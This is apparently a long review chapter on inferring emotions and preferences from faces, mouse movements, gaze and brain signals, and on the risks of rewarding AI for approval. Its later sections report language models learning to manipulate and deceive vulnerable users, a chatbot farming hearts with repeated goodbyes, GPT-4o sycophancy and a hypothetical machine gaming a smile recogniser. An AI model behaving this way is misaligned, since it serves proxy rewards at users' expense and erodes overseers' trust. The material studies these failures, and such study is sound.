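Scores also fall when the expressions are spontaneous. Küster and colleagues describe tests of commercial software that recognised 70–90% of standard posed expressions. When people reacted naturally to emotional pictures, software that had done well on posed faces was barely better than chance at telling whether the reaction was positive or negative. Those programs are now old, but scores on recent datasets may still understate the drop. Researchers often treat the internet pictures in AffectNet and RAF-DB as natural, but Khan and Stinson judged 46.5% of their AffectNet sample and 35.3% of their RAF-DB sample to be posed.

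These shares are rough. Khan and Stinson drew equal numbers of pictures for each emotion, although both datasets contain far more happy faces than others. They also counted a smile as posed if the cheeks were not raised, but people can raise their cheeks on purpose. Their other clues were plain backgrounds, studio lighting and recognisable actors. A more exact count would require knowing how each picture was made.

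### Tests against people's own reports

A few datasets include labels from the people who had the feelings. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, trained models on observers' ratings of podcast clips and then tested them on two other collections of speech for which speakers had rated themselves. They measured agreement with the concordance correlation coefficient,

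CCC = 2ρσₓσᵧ / [σₓ² + σᵧ² + (μₓ − μᵧ)²]

where ρ is the ordinary correlation between predictions and ratings, σ is a standard deviation and μ an average. A perfect match scores 1. Predictions that rise and fall exactly with the ratings but are always one standard deviation too high score only 0.67, so the measure penalises a system that reads everyone as a little too happy.

One collection consists of 273 monologues by people who were not acting and who rated their feelings straight afterwards.

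| What the model predicted | Agreement with observers | Agreement with the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Arousal, from the voice | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Valence, from the transcript | 0.64 | 0.31 |

The comparison is slightly unfair, because observers rated short segments and speakers rated whole monologues. But the observers did no better than the models, which had learned to judge like them. When the observers' ratings were averaged over a monologue, their agreement with the speaker's own ratings was 0.35 for valence and −0.18 for arousal, so observers could not tell how excited these speakers felt.

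In the other collection, actors rated their own performances after watching the recordings. The models' predictions matched these self-ratings almost as well as they matched observers' ratings, with agreement of 0.53 for arousal and 0.42 for valence when predicting from the voice. El-Tawil and colleagues suggest that the timing of the self-ratings partly explains the close match. An actor watching a recording judges it partly as an observer would, so even a person's own label can measure how they appeared.

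Agreement on valence depended heavily on how personally significant the topic was to the speaker. El-Tawil and colleagues had a language model rate the significance of each monologue from 1 to 5. The same model's valence predictions agreed with the speakers' own reports at 0.80 for the most significant monologues and at close to zero for the least significant. The researchers checked only a tenth of the significance ratings, looking for obvious errors. If the pattern holds, an assistant could trust its valence readings when its owner discusses something as significant as a divorce, but should mostly ignore them during small talk about the weather.

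Results for written posts were similar. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues asked 123 social media users to label the emotions in 729 of their own posts, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Other people and five language models then labelled the same posts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, how well they agreed with the users' own labels ranged from 0 to 0.45 for individual emotions.

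| Who labelled the posts | Share of chosen emotions the author had also chosen | Share of the author's emotions found |
|---|---|---|
| People of the author's age group, gender and race | 38% | 29% |
| People who differed in at least two of these | 36% | 24% |
| Language models | 38% | 50% |

The language models identified more of the writers' emotions, and the share of their answers that were wrong was no higher. They were still wrong more often than right. Giving them the writer's age, gender and race helped only slightly.

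Writers labeled their own posts with the emotions they believed the posts expressed, sometimes months after writing them. An unhappy person could therefore label their own cheerful post "joy". Li and colleagues are right that outsiders' labels are a poor substitute for writers' own labels, but those labels are also statements and have the same weaknesses as other statements.

### Errors that differ between groups

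A classifier that is equally unreliable for everyone adds noise, but one that rates some people's faces as angrier than others' will cause a system that serves many people to misjudge who is content. Khan and Stinson tested two models, one trained on AffectNet and the other on RAF-DB, using FairFace, a collection of faces balanced by race labels that observers had assigned. They examined the faces that the models labeled angry, sad, contemptuous or disgusted.

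| Race as seen by observers | Smiling, as share of faces labelled negative | Neutral, as share of faces labelled negative |
|---|---|---|
| White | 23.4% | 32.7% |
| Black | 33.0% | 51.2% |
| East Asian | 35.6% | 47.8% |
| Indian | 35.2% | 53.9% |
| Southeast Asian | 37.7% | 41.6% |
| Latino | 29.8% (no reliable difference from white) | 42.7% |

Even for white faces, more than half of the negative labels went to people who were smiling or had no expression, and for Indian faces it was 89%. Most people in FairFace are smiling, so frowns are rare and false alarms easily outnumber them. The same problem would occur with a camera in a reasonably happy home.

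The table doesn't show how likely a smiling Black person is to receive a negative label, because that also depends on how many people in each group were smiling. A group with more smiles would have more false alarms on smiling faces even if the model mislabelled such faces at the same rate in every group. The results for neutral faces are some evidence that this isn't the whole explanation, because the share of mistakes was higher for every other group there too. Khan and Stinson suspect the training data. Only 4% of the pictures they sampled showed people with the darkest skin tones. More varied pictures might help, but not if labellers are quicker to see anger in faces of another race, as some of the studies the two cite suggest.

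### Emotional cues in ChatGPT conversations

The largest use of text classifiers in this area comes from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) wanted to know, without anyone reading users' conversations, how often people use the chatbot in emotional ways. They wrote 25 classifiers, each a question that a language model answers with yes, no or unsure.

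Five broad classifiers test for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and dependence on the chatbot. If one is positive, narrower questions follow, such as whether the user is seeking support or whether the chatbot has used a pet name. Phang and colleagues ran the classifiers on more than 3 million conversations. Most users in the heavy-use group almost never triggered them, but a small number triggered them in over half of their conversations.

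The researchers compared the classifiers' results with survey answers from about 400 users. Users who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend more often triggered the broad classifiers and the ones for seeking support and expressing affection. In a separate four-week trial with 981 participants, those who reported more loneliness at the start also generally triggered the classifiers more often.

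So the classifiers detect something that people also report about themselves. But these comparisons use group averages, and the survey covered how people saw ChatGPT, not how they felt during a conversation. A pattern across 400 people can be real even if the classifier is often wrong about individuals. Phang and colleagues accept that it will misclassify some conversations, and present the results as descriptive statistics. A closer test would compare the classifier's results for each conversation with how the user felt at the time. The trial's data would suit this test, because participants rated their valence and arousal after each day's session.

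Long conversations create a further difficulty. In the trial, a conversation counted as positive if any single message triggered the classifier. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages, it will flag a conversation of n messages by mistake with probability

1 − 0.99ⁿ

assuming that the errors are independent. For 5 messages that is about 5%, and for 50 messages about 39%. Someone who talks at length would look more emotional than someone who is brief. Phang and colleagues point out this bias and include an analysis that adjusts for it. An assistant that kept a running record of its owner's moods would need a similar correction.

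### Legal limits in the European Union

The European Union's 2024 AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act's preamble justifies the ban partly by the imbalance of power at work and in education. It also says that emotion recognition has limited reliability and lacks specificity, the two properties Barrett and colleagues looked for in expressions.

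The ban has an exception for medical and safety purposes. The European Commission interprets it narrowly in its February 2025 guidelines, so an employer can't rely on it to monitor staff for burnout or general stress. Pain and tiredness don't count as emotions under the Act, so the ban doesn't stop a company from using a system that warns drivers when they are falling asleep.

The Act defines emotion recognition as working from biometric data, such as faces and voices. According to the guidelines, the ban does not cover software that infers emotions only from what people write, so it would not apply to classifiers like those of Phang and colleagues. A system may also detect that someone is smiling, as long as it does not infer an emotion from it. The tutor that Feng and colleagues tested would probably break the ban in a European school. Its vision software detects only that a student is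 knitting their eyebrows, but it passes this information to the language model so that the model can respond to the student's emotional state.

The ban covers workplaces and schools, so it does not apply to a household assistant unless the assistant also watches a cleaner or a nanny at work. The Act classes permitted uses of emotion recognition from biometric data as high-risk and requires developers to manage the risks and provide for human oversight. Those duties were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

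## Experiments in which machines learn from people's reactions

Some researchers train a model to infer how good or bad an event was for people directly from their reactions, without labeling their emotions. They do this because a machine that serves people needs to determine whether to repeat its last action, and it can do that without naming an emotion.

People seldom tell machines what they think of them, which is one reason to use their reactions. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a collection of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations in which fewer than 39,000, or under 4%, contained any feedback from the user. Much of that feedback was as vague as "wrong". Implicit feedback, meaning reactions such as frowns, nods and mouse movements that people don't intend as instructions to the system, takes no extra effort from the user.

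### A hidden reward function and delayed reactions

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, gave the problem a formal definition. They started from the Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions that most IRL methods also use. It specifies the possible situations, the available actions, the probability that an action leads from one situation to another, a discount factor and a reward function. In their version, the reward function belongs to a person and the machine can't observe it. The machine instead receives observations x, such as video of the person's face. A function Ξ gives the probability of each observation:

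Ξ(x | trajectory, R)

The trajectory is the sequence of situations and actions so far, and R is the person's reward function. The machine has to act so that the discounted sum of rewards under R is as large as possible. Bayes' rule shows how it can learn about R along the way:

P(R | x, trajectory) ∝ Ξ(x | trajectory, R) × P(R)

Ξ is like the planner in inverse reinforcement learning, except that it turns rewards into reactions instead of choices. This lets a machine learn from someone who only watches. But Ξ is as hard to identify as the planner, because opposite reward functions can fit the same data. Someone who smiles whenever a robot brings crisps may like crisps and smile at good events, or dislike crisps and smile at bad ones. Researchers have to assume what Ξ is like or measure it in cases where they already know R.

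Reactions are a noisy signal because a person may react a few seconds after an event, or before it if they see it coming, or may be reacting to something else in the room. Cui and colleagues assume that R stays the same over time, but that reactions also depend on what the person has come to expect. A person may wince less at the fifth cup a robot drops than at the first, even though the damage is the same.

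### Paying people to care about a simulated taxi

To make R known, Cui and colleagues paid people according to it. They recruited 17 people, mostly computer science students, to watch a simulated taxi drive around an 8-by-8 grid. Each observer began with $12 in poker chips and spent $4 to lease the taxi for each of three sessions. The taxi earned the observer $6 for every passenger it picked up, and cost the observer $1 for every roadblock and $5 for every parked car it hit. At the end, the observers exchanged their chips for a gift card.

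The taxi switched at random between heading for passengers, roadblocks and parked cars, which gave the observers plenty to react to. To discourage the observers from signalling deliberately, the researchers told them only that their reactions were being recorded for research.

Before relying on a network, the six authors tested whether they could interpret the faces themselves. Each author watched one recording of every observer beside a replay of the drive in which coloured shapes hid what the objects were. The author then ranked the three kinds of object by reward. Kendall's rank correlation measures how well such a ranking matches the truth:

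τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / (all pairs)

τ runs from −1 to 1, and random rankings average 0. The authors' averages were 0.57, 0.29, 0.26, 0.22, 0.10 and −0.18, with a mean of 0.21. That mean corresponds to putting about 60% of the pairs in the right order, and the best author managed about 78%. After the researchers corrected for testing six people, only that author did reliably better than chance. The faces therefore contained usable information, but even most of the people who had designed the experiment struggled to extract it.

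For the automatic version, free software measured the observers' action units and head movements. A neural network took a short stretch of these measurements and estimated the probabilities that the event had been worth +6, −1 and −5. The researchers gave the network no information about the taxi or the map so that they could later apply it to other tasks.

The system combined many such estimates. The three rewards can be assigned to the three objects in six ways, all equally likely at the start. Suppose the taxi reaches a passenger and the network estimates from the observer's face a 50% probability that the event was worth +6, 30% that it was worth −1 and 20% that it was worth −5. The two assignments in which a passenger is worth +6 then have a combined probability of 50%. After a second identical reading, this rises to about 66%, if the two readings are independent.

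On recordings of the same observers that were left out of training, the network's rankings were significantly better than chance (p = 0.002). Cui and colleagues also ran a live test in which the taxi changed its driving in response to the observer's face. Because of the pandemic, they tested ten unpaid friends at home. The taxi did better than random driving in nine of the ten sessions, and in seven the system ended up favouring rewards that led to the best driving. This is encouraging because the network had not been trained on these people, but friends helping with an experiment may be unusually attentive and expressive.

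The researchers then applied the network to a real robot arm that was supposed to put cans in a recycling bin. Fourteen of the original observers watched the arm, earning $2 for each can and losing $1 for each wrong object. When the researchers averaged the network's scores across these observers, its ranking of eight arm movements correlated with the true ranking at τ = 0.70. Reactions to a taxi can thus help evaluate a very different machine, though part of this success probably comes from averaging over 14 people.

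Smiles were among the most common reactions to the taxi, but they were not strongly linked to either good or bad events. Frowns and nods were more informative. Several earlier systems had treated every smile as praise, which would have added mostly noise in this experiment.

### What the payment takes for granted

The payment gives the researchers a known reward function only if the observers' feelings match what they are paid. Someone who finds crashes funny may enjoy one that costs them $5. The payments also rewarded what most people think a taxi should do even when they have no stake in it, which is to pick up passengers and avoid parked cars. Paying a second group for crashes would have helped to separate the effect of the money from people's existing views about driving. If the network could still identify which events earned that group money, their faces would show what they wanted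 to happen and not just what looked like good driving.

Liking, wanting and approving also coincide in this experiment. An observer presumably enjoys earning $6, wants it, and sees nothing wrong with it. The experiment therefore can't show which of the three the network detected, and it included no case like the Doritos, where they conflict.

The observers had nothing to do but watch the taxi, so the researchers could assume that most reactions were to it. They also trained the network only on moments when the taxi had hit or collected something. When the researchers tried to predict how good each of the taxi's decisions was, their models did no better than guessing the average. One reason may be that a face barely changes between neighbouring moments, even though their labels can differ. A household robot would get little help from a method that detects a broken vase but not the careless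 turn that led to it.

The size of a loss was also hard to detect, because single gestures looked much the same after a $1 loss as after a $5 loss.

### Museum visitors training Mario

*Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) used deliberate feedback, rather than money, as the true answer. It used TAMER, a method in which a person watches a program act and presses one key for good behaviour and another for bad. The program learns to predict these ratings, and in this experiment it chose the action it predicted would be rated highest. Because people take a moment to press a key, TAMER spreads each rating over the program's recent actions, weighting each action by how likely a delay of that length is.

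At a science museum in Amsterdam, 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 spent up to 15 minutes training a program to play a version of Super Mario. The researchers kept the data from 498 of them. They told some trainers that their facial expressions would count as feedback along with their key presses, although only the key presses affected the program. They also showed some trainers a leaderboard with the scores of the friends or relatives training beside them.

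Li and colleagues then trained a network to predict, from two seconds of video around each keypress, whether the trainer had pressed "good" or "bad". They tested it on people who were not in its training data.

| What the trainers experienced | Keypresses guessed correctly |
|---|---|
| Neither instruction nor leaderboard | 66% |
| Instruction to use facial expressions | 70% |
| Leaderboard | 73% |
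| Both | 78% |

Random guessing scored about 50%. The 66% is the closest estimate of what a machine could expect from people who are not trying to communicate with their faces, although these people were still deliberately judging Mario. Trainers who were told that their faces counted exaggerated their expressions, so they were partly giving the same feedback twice. The leaderboard had a larger effect even though those trainers were not told this, which suggests that people's faces also become easier to interpret when they care more about the result.

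To test whether faces could replace the keys, the researchers replayed the recorded sessions and substituted the network's guesses for the keypresses. In the first three groups, Mario learned only slightly better than from random feedback. In the group with both the instruction and the leaderboard, Mario reached a score of about 10, compared with about 20 if every guess had been right. The trainers were not reacting to Mario in these replays, so the test can't show what would happen if they saw it respond wrongly to their reactions and tried to correct it.

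The game score is also a doubtful measure of success. After a while, trainers began teaching Mario things that earned no points, like collecting mushrooms, and scores fell even when the program learned from the real keypresses. A program that followed its trainer's wishes more closely could have scored worse. A better test for value learning would be whether Mario did what its trainer was trying to teach.

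### Mouse and eye movements over chatbot answers

Chatbot users' mouse movements are easy to record, even though most users are not on camera. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) collected mouse and gaze data from 59 online workers in 1,336 tasks for *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*. In each task, the worker chose a topic and asked at least three questions about it. In about half of the tasks, answers from two language models appeared side by side and the worker said which was better. A program recorded the position of the mouse about ten times a second and used the worker's webcam to estimate where they were looking.

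The researchers then tried to predict which answer each worker had preferred. Models that had only the text of the question and answers were right about 55% of the time, hardly better than chance. Adding both mouse and gaze data raised this to 64%. Adding only mouse data raised it to 63%, and adding only gaze data raised it to 61%.

The 64% accuracy is probably somewhat too high, because Chang and colleagues selected the 50 most useful measurements using all their data, including the comparisons they later tested the model on. When the model used every measurement, its accuracy was 61%, which is about five percentage points better than with the text alone, rather than nine.

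The researchers also tested whether the predictions could improve other models. They trained eight small language models, raising the probability of the answers that, according to the predictions, the workers had preferred and lowering the probability of the others. A larger language model then graded the models' answers from 1 to 10.

| Source of the preferences used in training | Average improvement in grade |
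|---|---|
| What workers said they preferred | 0.11 |
| Prediction from text | 0.12 |
| Prediction from gaze and text length | 0.11 |
| Prediction from mouse and text length | 0.35 |
| Prediction from all of these | 0.19 |

Surprisingly, mouse data produced a larger improvement than the preferences they were meant to predict. One explanation is that the training method could give more weight to confident predictions, whereas the workers' own choices came with no measure of confidence and required a different version of the method. The comparison therefore doesn't show that mouse data reveal people's preferences better than people can state them. The most accurate predictor also produced a smaller improvement than the second most accurate. Chang and colleagues suspect that noise in the webcam data hurt the results, especially for long answers.

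The traces mostly reflect reading. A long answer did not fit in its box, so workers had to move the mouse there to scroll, and the mouse closely followed their eyes. With short answers, which needed no scrolling, mouse and gaze were only weakly related, and the predictor relied much more on gaze. Some of the most useful measurements were how long workers spent on an answer and how far into it they got.

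People tend to finish what they like, but they may also linger over an answer because it is confusing, or abandon a good one because they found what they needed in the first line. Other results suggest that the traces are only weakly related to how satisfied someone is. When workers rated a single answer from 1 to 5, the traces and text length together explained only about 5% of the variation in ratings, partly because workers seldom changed their rating during a session. At present, the traces are better evidence of which of two answers held someone's attention than of whether they enjoyed either.

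After one round of training on mouse data, the models wrote answers about 11% shorter than before. Many rounds of training on reading behaviour might still teach them to write longer answers, which give people more to scroll through.

### Blood flow in the brain

Since people can control their faces and scroll for many reasons, some researchers look for a more direct signal in the brain. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) used functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), in which a headband shines infrared light into the front of the brain and measures changes in blood flow. They recorded 25 people who watched or controlled a robot arm, a lunar lander and the game Flappy Bird. In the watching tasks, the program acted almost perfectly until a random moment, when it started to fail.

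Classifiers were used to predict from the brain data whether the program was performing well. Their average F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 67%, compared with 50% for chance. With three levels of performance, the average was 46%, compared with 33% for chance. But these classifiers had been trained on other data from the same people.

| Test | Two levels of performance | Three levels of performance |
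|---|---|---|
| New people | 44–54% | 26–33% |
| New people, after training on a fifth of their data | 52–57% | 35–51% |

The ranges cover all three tasks, with people both watching and controlling in each. On new people, the classifiers mostly performed at or below chance, and adding some of a person's own data raised them only modestly above chance. The problem was even clearer when the researchers predicted how far each action was from a near-perfect one. Their models explained about 80% of the variation in people they had trained on, but only 1% in new people in one task.

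Blood flow takes five to seven seconds to respond, so the classifiers used overlapping stretches of data about that long. If overlapping stretches from the same person appeared in both training and test data, a classifier could score well by recognising near-copies, which would help to explain the contrast. The contrast could also arise because brains respond differently from person to person. In either case, a new user would have to spend time calibrating the device. Santaniello and colleagues have not yet used the signal to train a program.

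### Electrical signals and conversations with an AI

Electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical activity at the scalp, responds much faster. When people notice a mistake, EEG recordings often show a pattern called an error-related potential. Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, used this pattern to train a simulated robot arm to move a can past obstacles. A classifier estimated the probability p that the brain was responding to an error, and the arm received a reward of 1 − p, alongside rewards for success and penalties for collisions. Late in training, the arm succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 0% without the brain signal and 54% with a detailed reward that engineers had written by hand.

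However, the brain data came from existing recordings of 12 people watching a different robot. None of them saw the simulated arm, so their brain activity can't have been a judgement of what it did. The recordings could carry information about the arm only if the simulator chose them to match the arm's mistakes, in which case the judgement came from a rule in the simulator. The experiment can at most show that a robot could learn from a signal as noisy as EEG.

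The results also depend on how much weight the signal gets. Kim found that the highest weight tested, 0.7, worked best. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025) used the same recordings with a slightly different reward. Success rose from 22% without the signal to 37% at a weight of 0.3, but fell to 14% at 0.5, perhaps because the arm became too cautious.

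In a pilot study, *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI*, Mihić Zidar, Klug and colleagues (2026) recorded four men's brain activity while they interacted with the machine itself, two to study mental workload and two to study agreement. For workload, the researchers trained a classifier on each man's brain activity while he did subtraction or relaxed. It was right 68% of the time for one man and 81% for the other. Both men then took part in a spelling contest run by a voice assistant, with words ranging from "book" to "antidisestablishmentarianism". The workload signal rose significantly over the ten rounds for the first man. For the second, it peaked around round seven and then fell, possibly because he had given up.

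The agreement classifier did worse outside the laboratory task. The other two men watched a cursor jump towards or away from a target and silently judged each move, and the classifier told good moves from bad with 67% and 64% accuracy. Then an AI agent read them sentences with expected endings or odd ones, such as someone tasting mould in her soup. The signal rose and fell throughout the conversation, with no clear response to the important words. It did much the same when the researchers ran the classifier continuously on the cursor task, so part of the problem is that the classifier needs to be given the time of each event.

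The researchers also suspect that the brain responds differently to an unexpected word than to a wrong move. Surprise is an even less reliable guide to what people value, because they can be delighted by a surprise and bored by an answer they expected. Mental workload is also ambiguous, since someone may enjoy working on a hard puzzle but resent filling in a hard form.

### What counted as the right answer

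The accuracy figures in these experiments are not comparable, because each design tested its signal against a different standard.

| Study | Signal | What counted as the right answer | How it could misrepresent what the person values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Face and head | Money the event earned or cost | The observer may care about something else |
| Li and colleagues | Face | Key the trainer pressed | The trainer may press in haste or by mistake |
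| Chang and colleagues | Mouse and gaze | Answer the worker said was better | The worker may not have read both with care |
| Santaniello and colleagues | Blood flow in the brain | How well the program performed | The observer may not notice or mind a failure |
| Mihić Zidar and colleagues | EEG | Type of task, or direction of the cursor | Effort and surprise can be welcome |

If a model is judged by how well it predicts keypresses or stated preferences, a perfect model would only reproduce the responses people would have given, including their errors. It would still be useful, because trainers press fewer keys as a session goes on and the model could supply the missing feedback. But it could not discover a pleasure that people do not report.

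Money and performance scores don't depend on what people say, but they require designers to decide in advance what is good for the observer. That decision is safe for a taxi that earns him $6 and much less safe for most things a household assistant does. None of the five studies compared its signal with how people said they felt at each event, although the researchers could have asked after a sample of events without disturbing the rest.

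A harder test would use events where what people like differs from what they approve of. Suppose someone asks a robot in the morning not to bring him crisps, but looks pleased when it brings them that evening. A network trained on the taxi recordings might well count the delivery as a success, and the robot would bring crisps again the next evening.

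## What happens when a system is rewarded for approval or happiness

A robot that brings its owner crisps every evening because he looks pleased does only minor harm. Bill Hibbard and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for several years about what a far more powerful machine would do if given a similar reward.

Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, published his proposal in 2001, and Yudkowsky (2006) quotes it in an email to several mailing lists. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build this recogniser into more intelligent machines as the source of their rewards. People's happiness would reinforce whatever a machine had just done, and their unhappiness would discourage it. The machines would also learn to predict people's future happiness and treat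 those predictions as rewards.

*Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design* explains why Hibbard preferred this approach to fixed rules such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Laws always contain ambiguities and conflicts, so somebody has to interpret them. Machines that interpreted their own laws would be under no real constraint, and human judges could not keep up with machines much more intelligent than themselves. Hibbard also anticipated some ways his own scheme could fail. For example, a machine rewarded for average happiness could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people, so he wanted machines to value each person separately, as a mother values each of her children.

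### Misread signals and empty signals

In a 2003 exchange that Hibbard (2003) quotes, Yudkowsky, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, objected that a drug he called "euphoride" would satisfy such a machine's goal, and so would quintillions of tiny mannequins with happy faces. In a 2006 draft of a book chapter, he asked whether the machine would fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiling faces.

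The drug and the mannequins illustrate different failures. The recogniser counts mannequins as happy people, and a better recogniser of smiles would help with that. It would do nothing about the drug, because people on euphoride really do smile. The machine has made them smile without giving them the things people value.

Hibbard (2006) answered that anyone able to build a superintelligent machine could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and that tiny pictures would certainly not fool it. By then he had also revised his design so that the recogniser would keep learning what happiness looks like, guided by people's agreement, because a fixed one would become outdated as the world changed.

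In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky argues that accuracy on familiar examples does not determine how a recogniser will treat unfamiliar ones. Suppose its training pictures show smiles, frowns, cats and boats, but no molecular smiley faces. A rule that counts molecular smiley faces as smiles fits those pictures exactly as well as a rule that excludes them. People exclude them because they know what the machine is for, which the pictures don't show.

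This problem gets worse as the machine becomes more capable. While it is too weak to make molecular smiley faces, nobody has a reason to correct it about them. Once it can make them, its programmers' frowns are far outweighed by a vast number of apparent smiles.

Hibbard was probably right that tiny pictures would not fool a good recogniser in an ordinary test. But the machine in Yudkowsky's argument searches for whatever the recogniser scores highest, so it could find errors even in a recogniser that is wrong about only one object in a million.

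Robin Lee Powell, another member of one of the mailing lists, raised the problem of empty signals again in 2006, suggesting that the machine could find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard replied in an email that June that his machines should go by expressions of long-term life satisfaction instead of immediate pleasure. He argued that most people would not say that someone with permanently stimulated pleasure centres was satisfied with life. To judge that, they look for love, meaningful work, physical activity and good conversation, and the machine would learn to look for the same things. He had given a more personal example in 2003, writing that hearing happiness in his wife's voice was one of his basic rewards, but that he had never considered drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

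This answer changes the target from something like liking to something closer to approving. The new target is better but much harder for the recogniser to detect, because someone's expression at dinner is little evidence of whether they have meaningful work. Hibbard would let the machine also consider what people say and how they live. The machine would then need the right model of how people's words and choices relate to what they value.

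Yudkowsky replies that a machine can fully understand what its makers meant and still pursue what they rewarded. If a recogniser covered exactly the facial expressions that Hibbard would call smiles, a powerful enough machine would wire people's faces into permanent smiles. If people's agreement defined happiness, the machine would mass-produce things that resembled programmers agreeing. Hibbard would say that his design makes people's judgement part of the reward, not just something the machine knows about. The main question is then whether engineers can build that judgement into the reward accurately enough before the machine can exploit the errors.

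Neither of them described an algorithm that would do this. Hibbard also complained that Yudkowsky's argument would count against any definition of values based on observable things. He is largely right, so the argument matters for every signal a value learner might use.

### Choosing the highest score

A mild version of the problem appears whenever someone picks the best-scoring option from a large number, even without superintelligence. This is the simplest form of the Goodhart effect (named after the economist Charles Goodhart), in which optimising a proxy weakens its link with the target.

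Suppose an assistant can give 100 different answers to a question. Each has a true value to the user, V, and a score, S = V + E, where E is an error unrelated to V. Let V and E both follow bell curves with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 100 draws from a bell curve lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the middle, so the winning answer scores about 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.5. To find how much of that is real, multiply the score by the share of its variance that comes from true value:

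E[V | S] = S × σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_E²)

E[V | S] is the expected true value of an answer with score S. The share here is one half, so the winner's true value is about 1.8.

| Standard deviation of the error | Average score of the winner | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 0.8 |

A designer who looked only at the scores would prefer the last row, although its winning answer is worth the least. The score reflects luck as well as value, so picking the highest score favours answers that had a lot of both.

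When the error has a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between scores and true values is 0.71 across all answers but about 0.30 among the top 1% by score. A designer who checked the score on ordinary answers would therefore overestimate how well it distinguishes between the best ones.

Still, optimisation helps in every row of the table. With 10,000 answers instead of 100 and an error of standard deviation 1, the winner's true value would rise from 1.8 to 2.7. Optimisation can do harm if the things that raise the error also lower the true value. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 3 and a correlation of −0.5 with true value, perhaps because flattery wins points and makes advice worse. The winner of 100 answers then scores about 6.6, but its true value is about −0.5, which is below the average of 0 for an answer picked at random.

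The error can come from the reward model, which predicts people's evaluations and may predict a thumbs-up that no user would give. It can also come from the approval itself, because users may give a thumbs-up to an answer that does them no good.

### Training assistants on hearts and thumbs

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models to get good feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to single them out and behaved properly with everyone else. The experiments show that this can happen, but because the users were simulated, they don't show how real people would react.

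Meta has since tried something similar with real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji that people can attach to replies from Meta's chatbot. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart. The researchers chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. This is only a correlation, and people who like the chatbot may be more likely both to give hearts and to come back.

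Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which ones would get a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from live users. None of those versions had been directly optimised for hearts, so this did not guarantee that the score would still predict hearts after such optimisation.

The researchers then trained three versions of a Llama model. They kept the weights on helpfulness and safety the same and varied the weight on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

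| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts from users, compared with weight 0 | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score, compared with weight 0 | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A gain of 28% means about 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000. The 9.7% gain is less certain, and the true figure could be anywhere from about 1% to 19%.

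Replies became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and companionship. The two optimised versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions and tended to close the conversation. Users often give a heart as a conversation ends, so replies containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have one. One optimised version answered a greeting by saying that it had been nice chatting. When a user typed gibberish, the version with the highest weight said goodbye repeatedly.

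Those repeated goodbyes look like misread signals. The reward model had learned to associate farewells with hearts, and it probably kept scoring farewells highly even where few people would send a heart. But real hearts did increase, so the model was not wrong overall. If people gave the extra hearts to replies that served them less well, those hearts were empty signals.

The lower helpfulness scores suggest this, though not conclusively. They come from another reward model, trained on the preferences of paid annotators. Han and colleagues note that optimising for hearts leaves less capacity for improving helpfulness, which could explain part of the fall. The test did not measure whether users were better off.

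The researchers limited the goodbyes by keeping the weight on hearts low, and they considered 0.1 a healthy balance. For later versions, they suggest optimising for hearts only where the helpfulness score is high, so that a farewell is rewarded only when the user plausibly wants to stop. They also found that the reward model gave low scores to proper refusals of dangerous requests, because people rarely reward a refusal. Filtering the training data hardly helped, so they relied on the separate safety reward.

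In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model that ran ChatGPT, and discovered only after release that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This was an extreme case of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how a model update led to sycophancy. The update combined several changes, one of which added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

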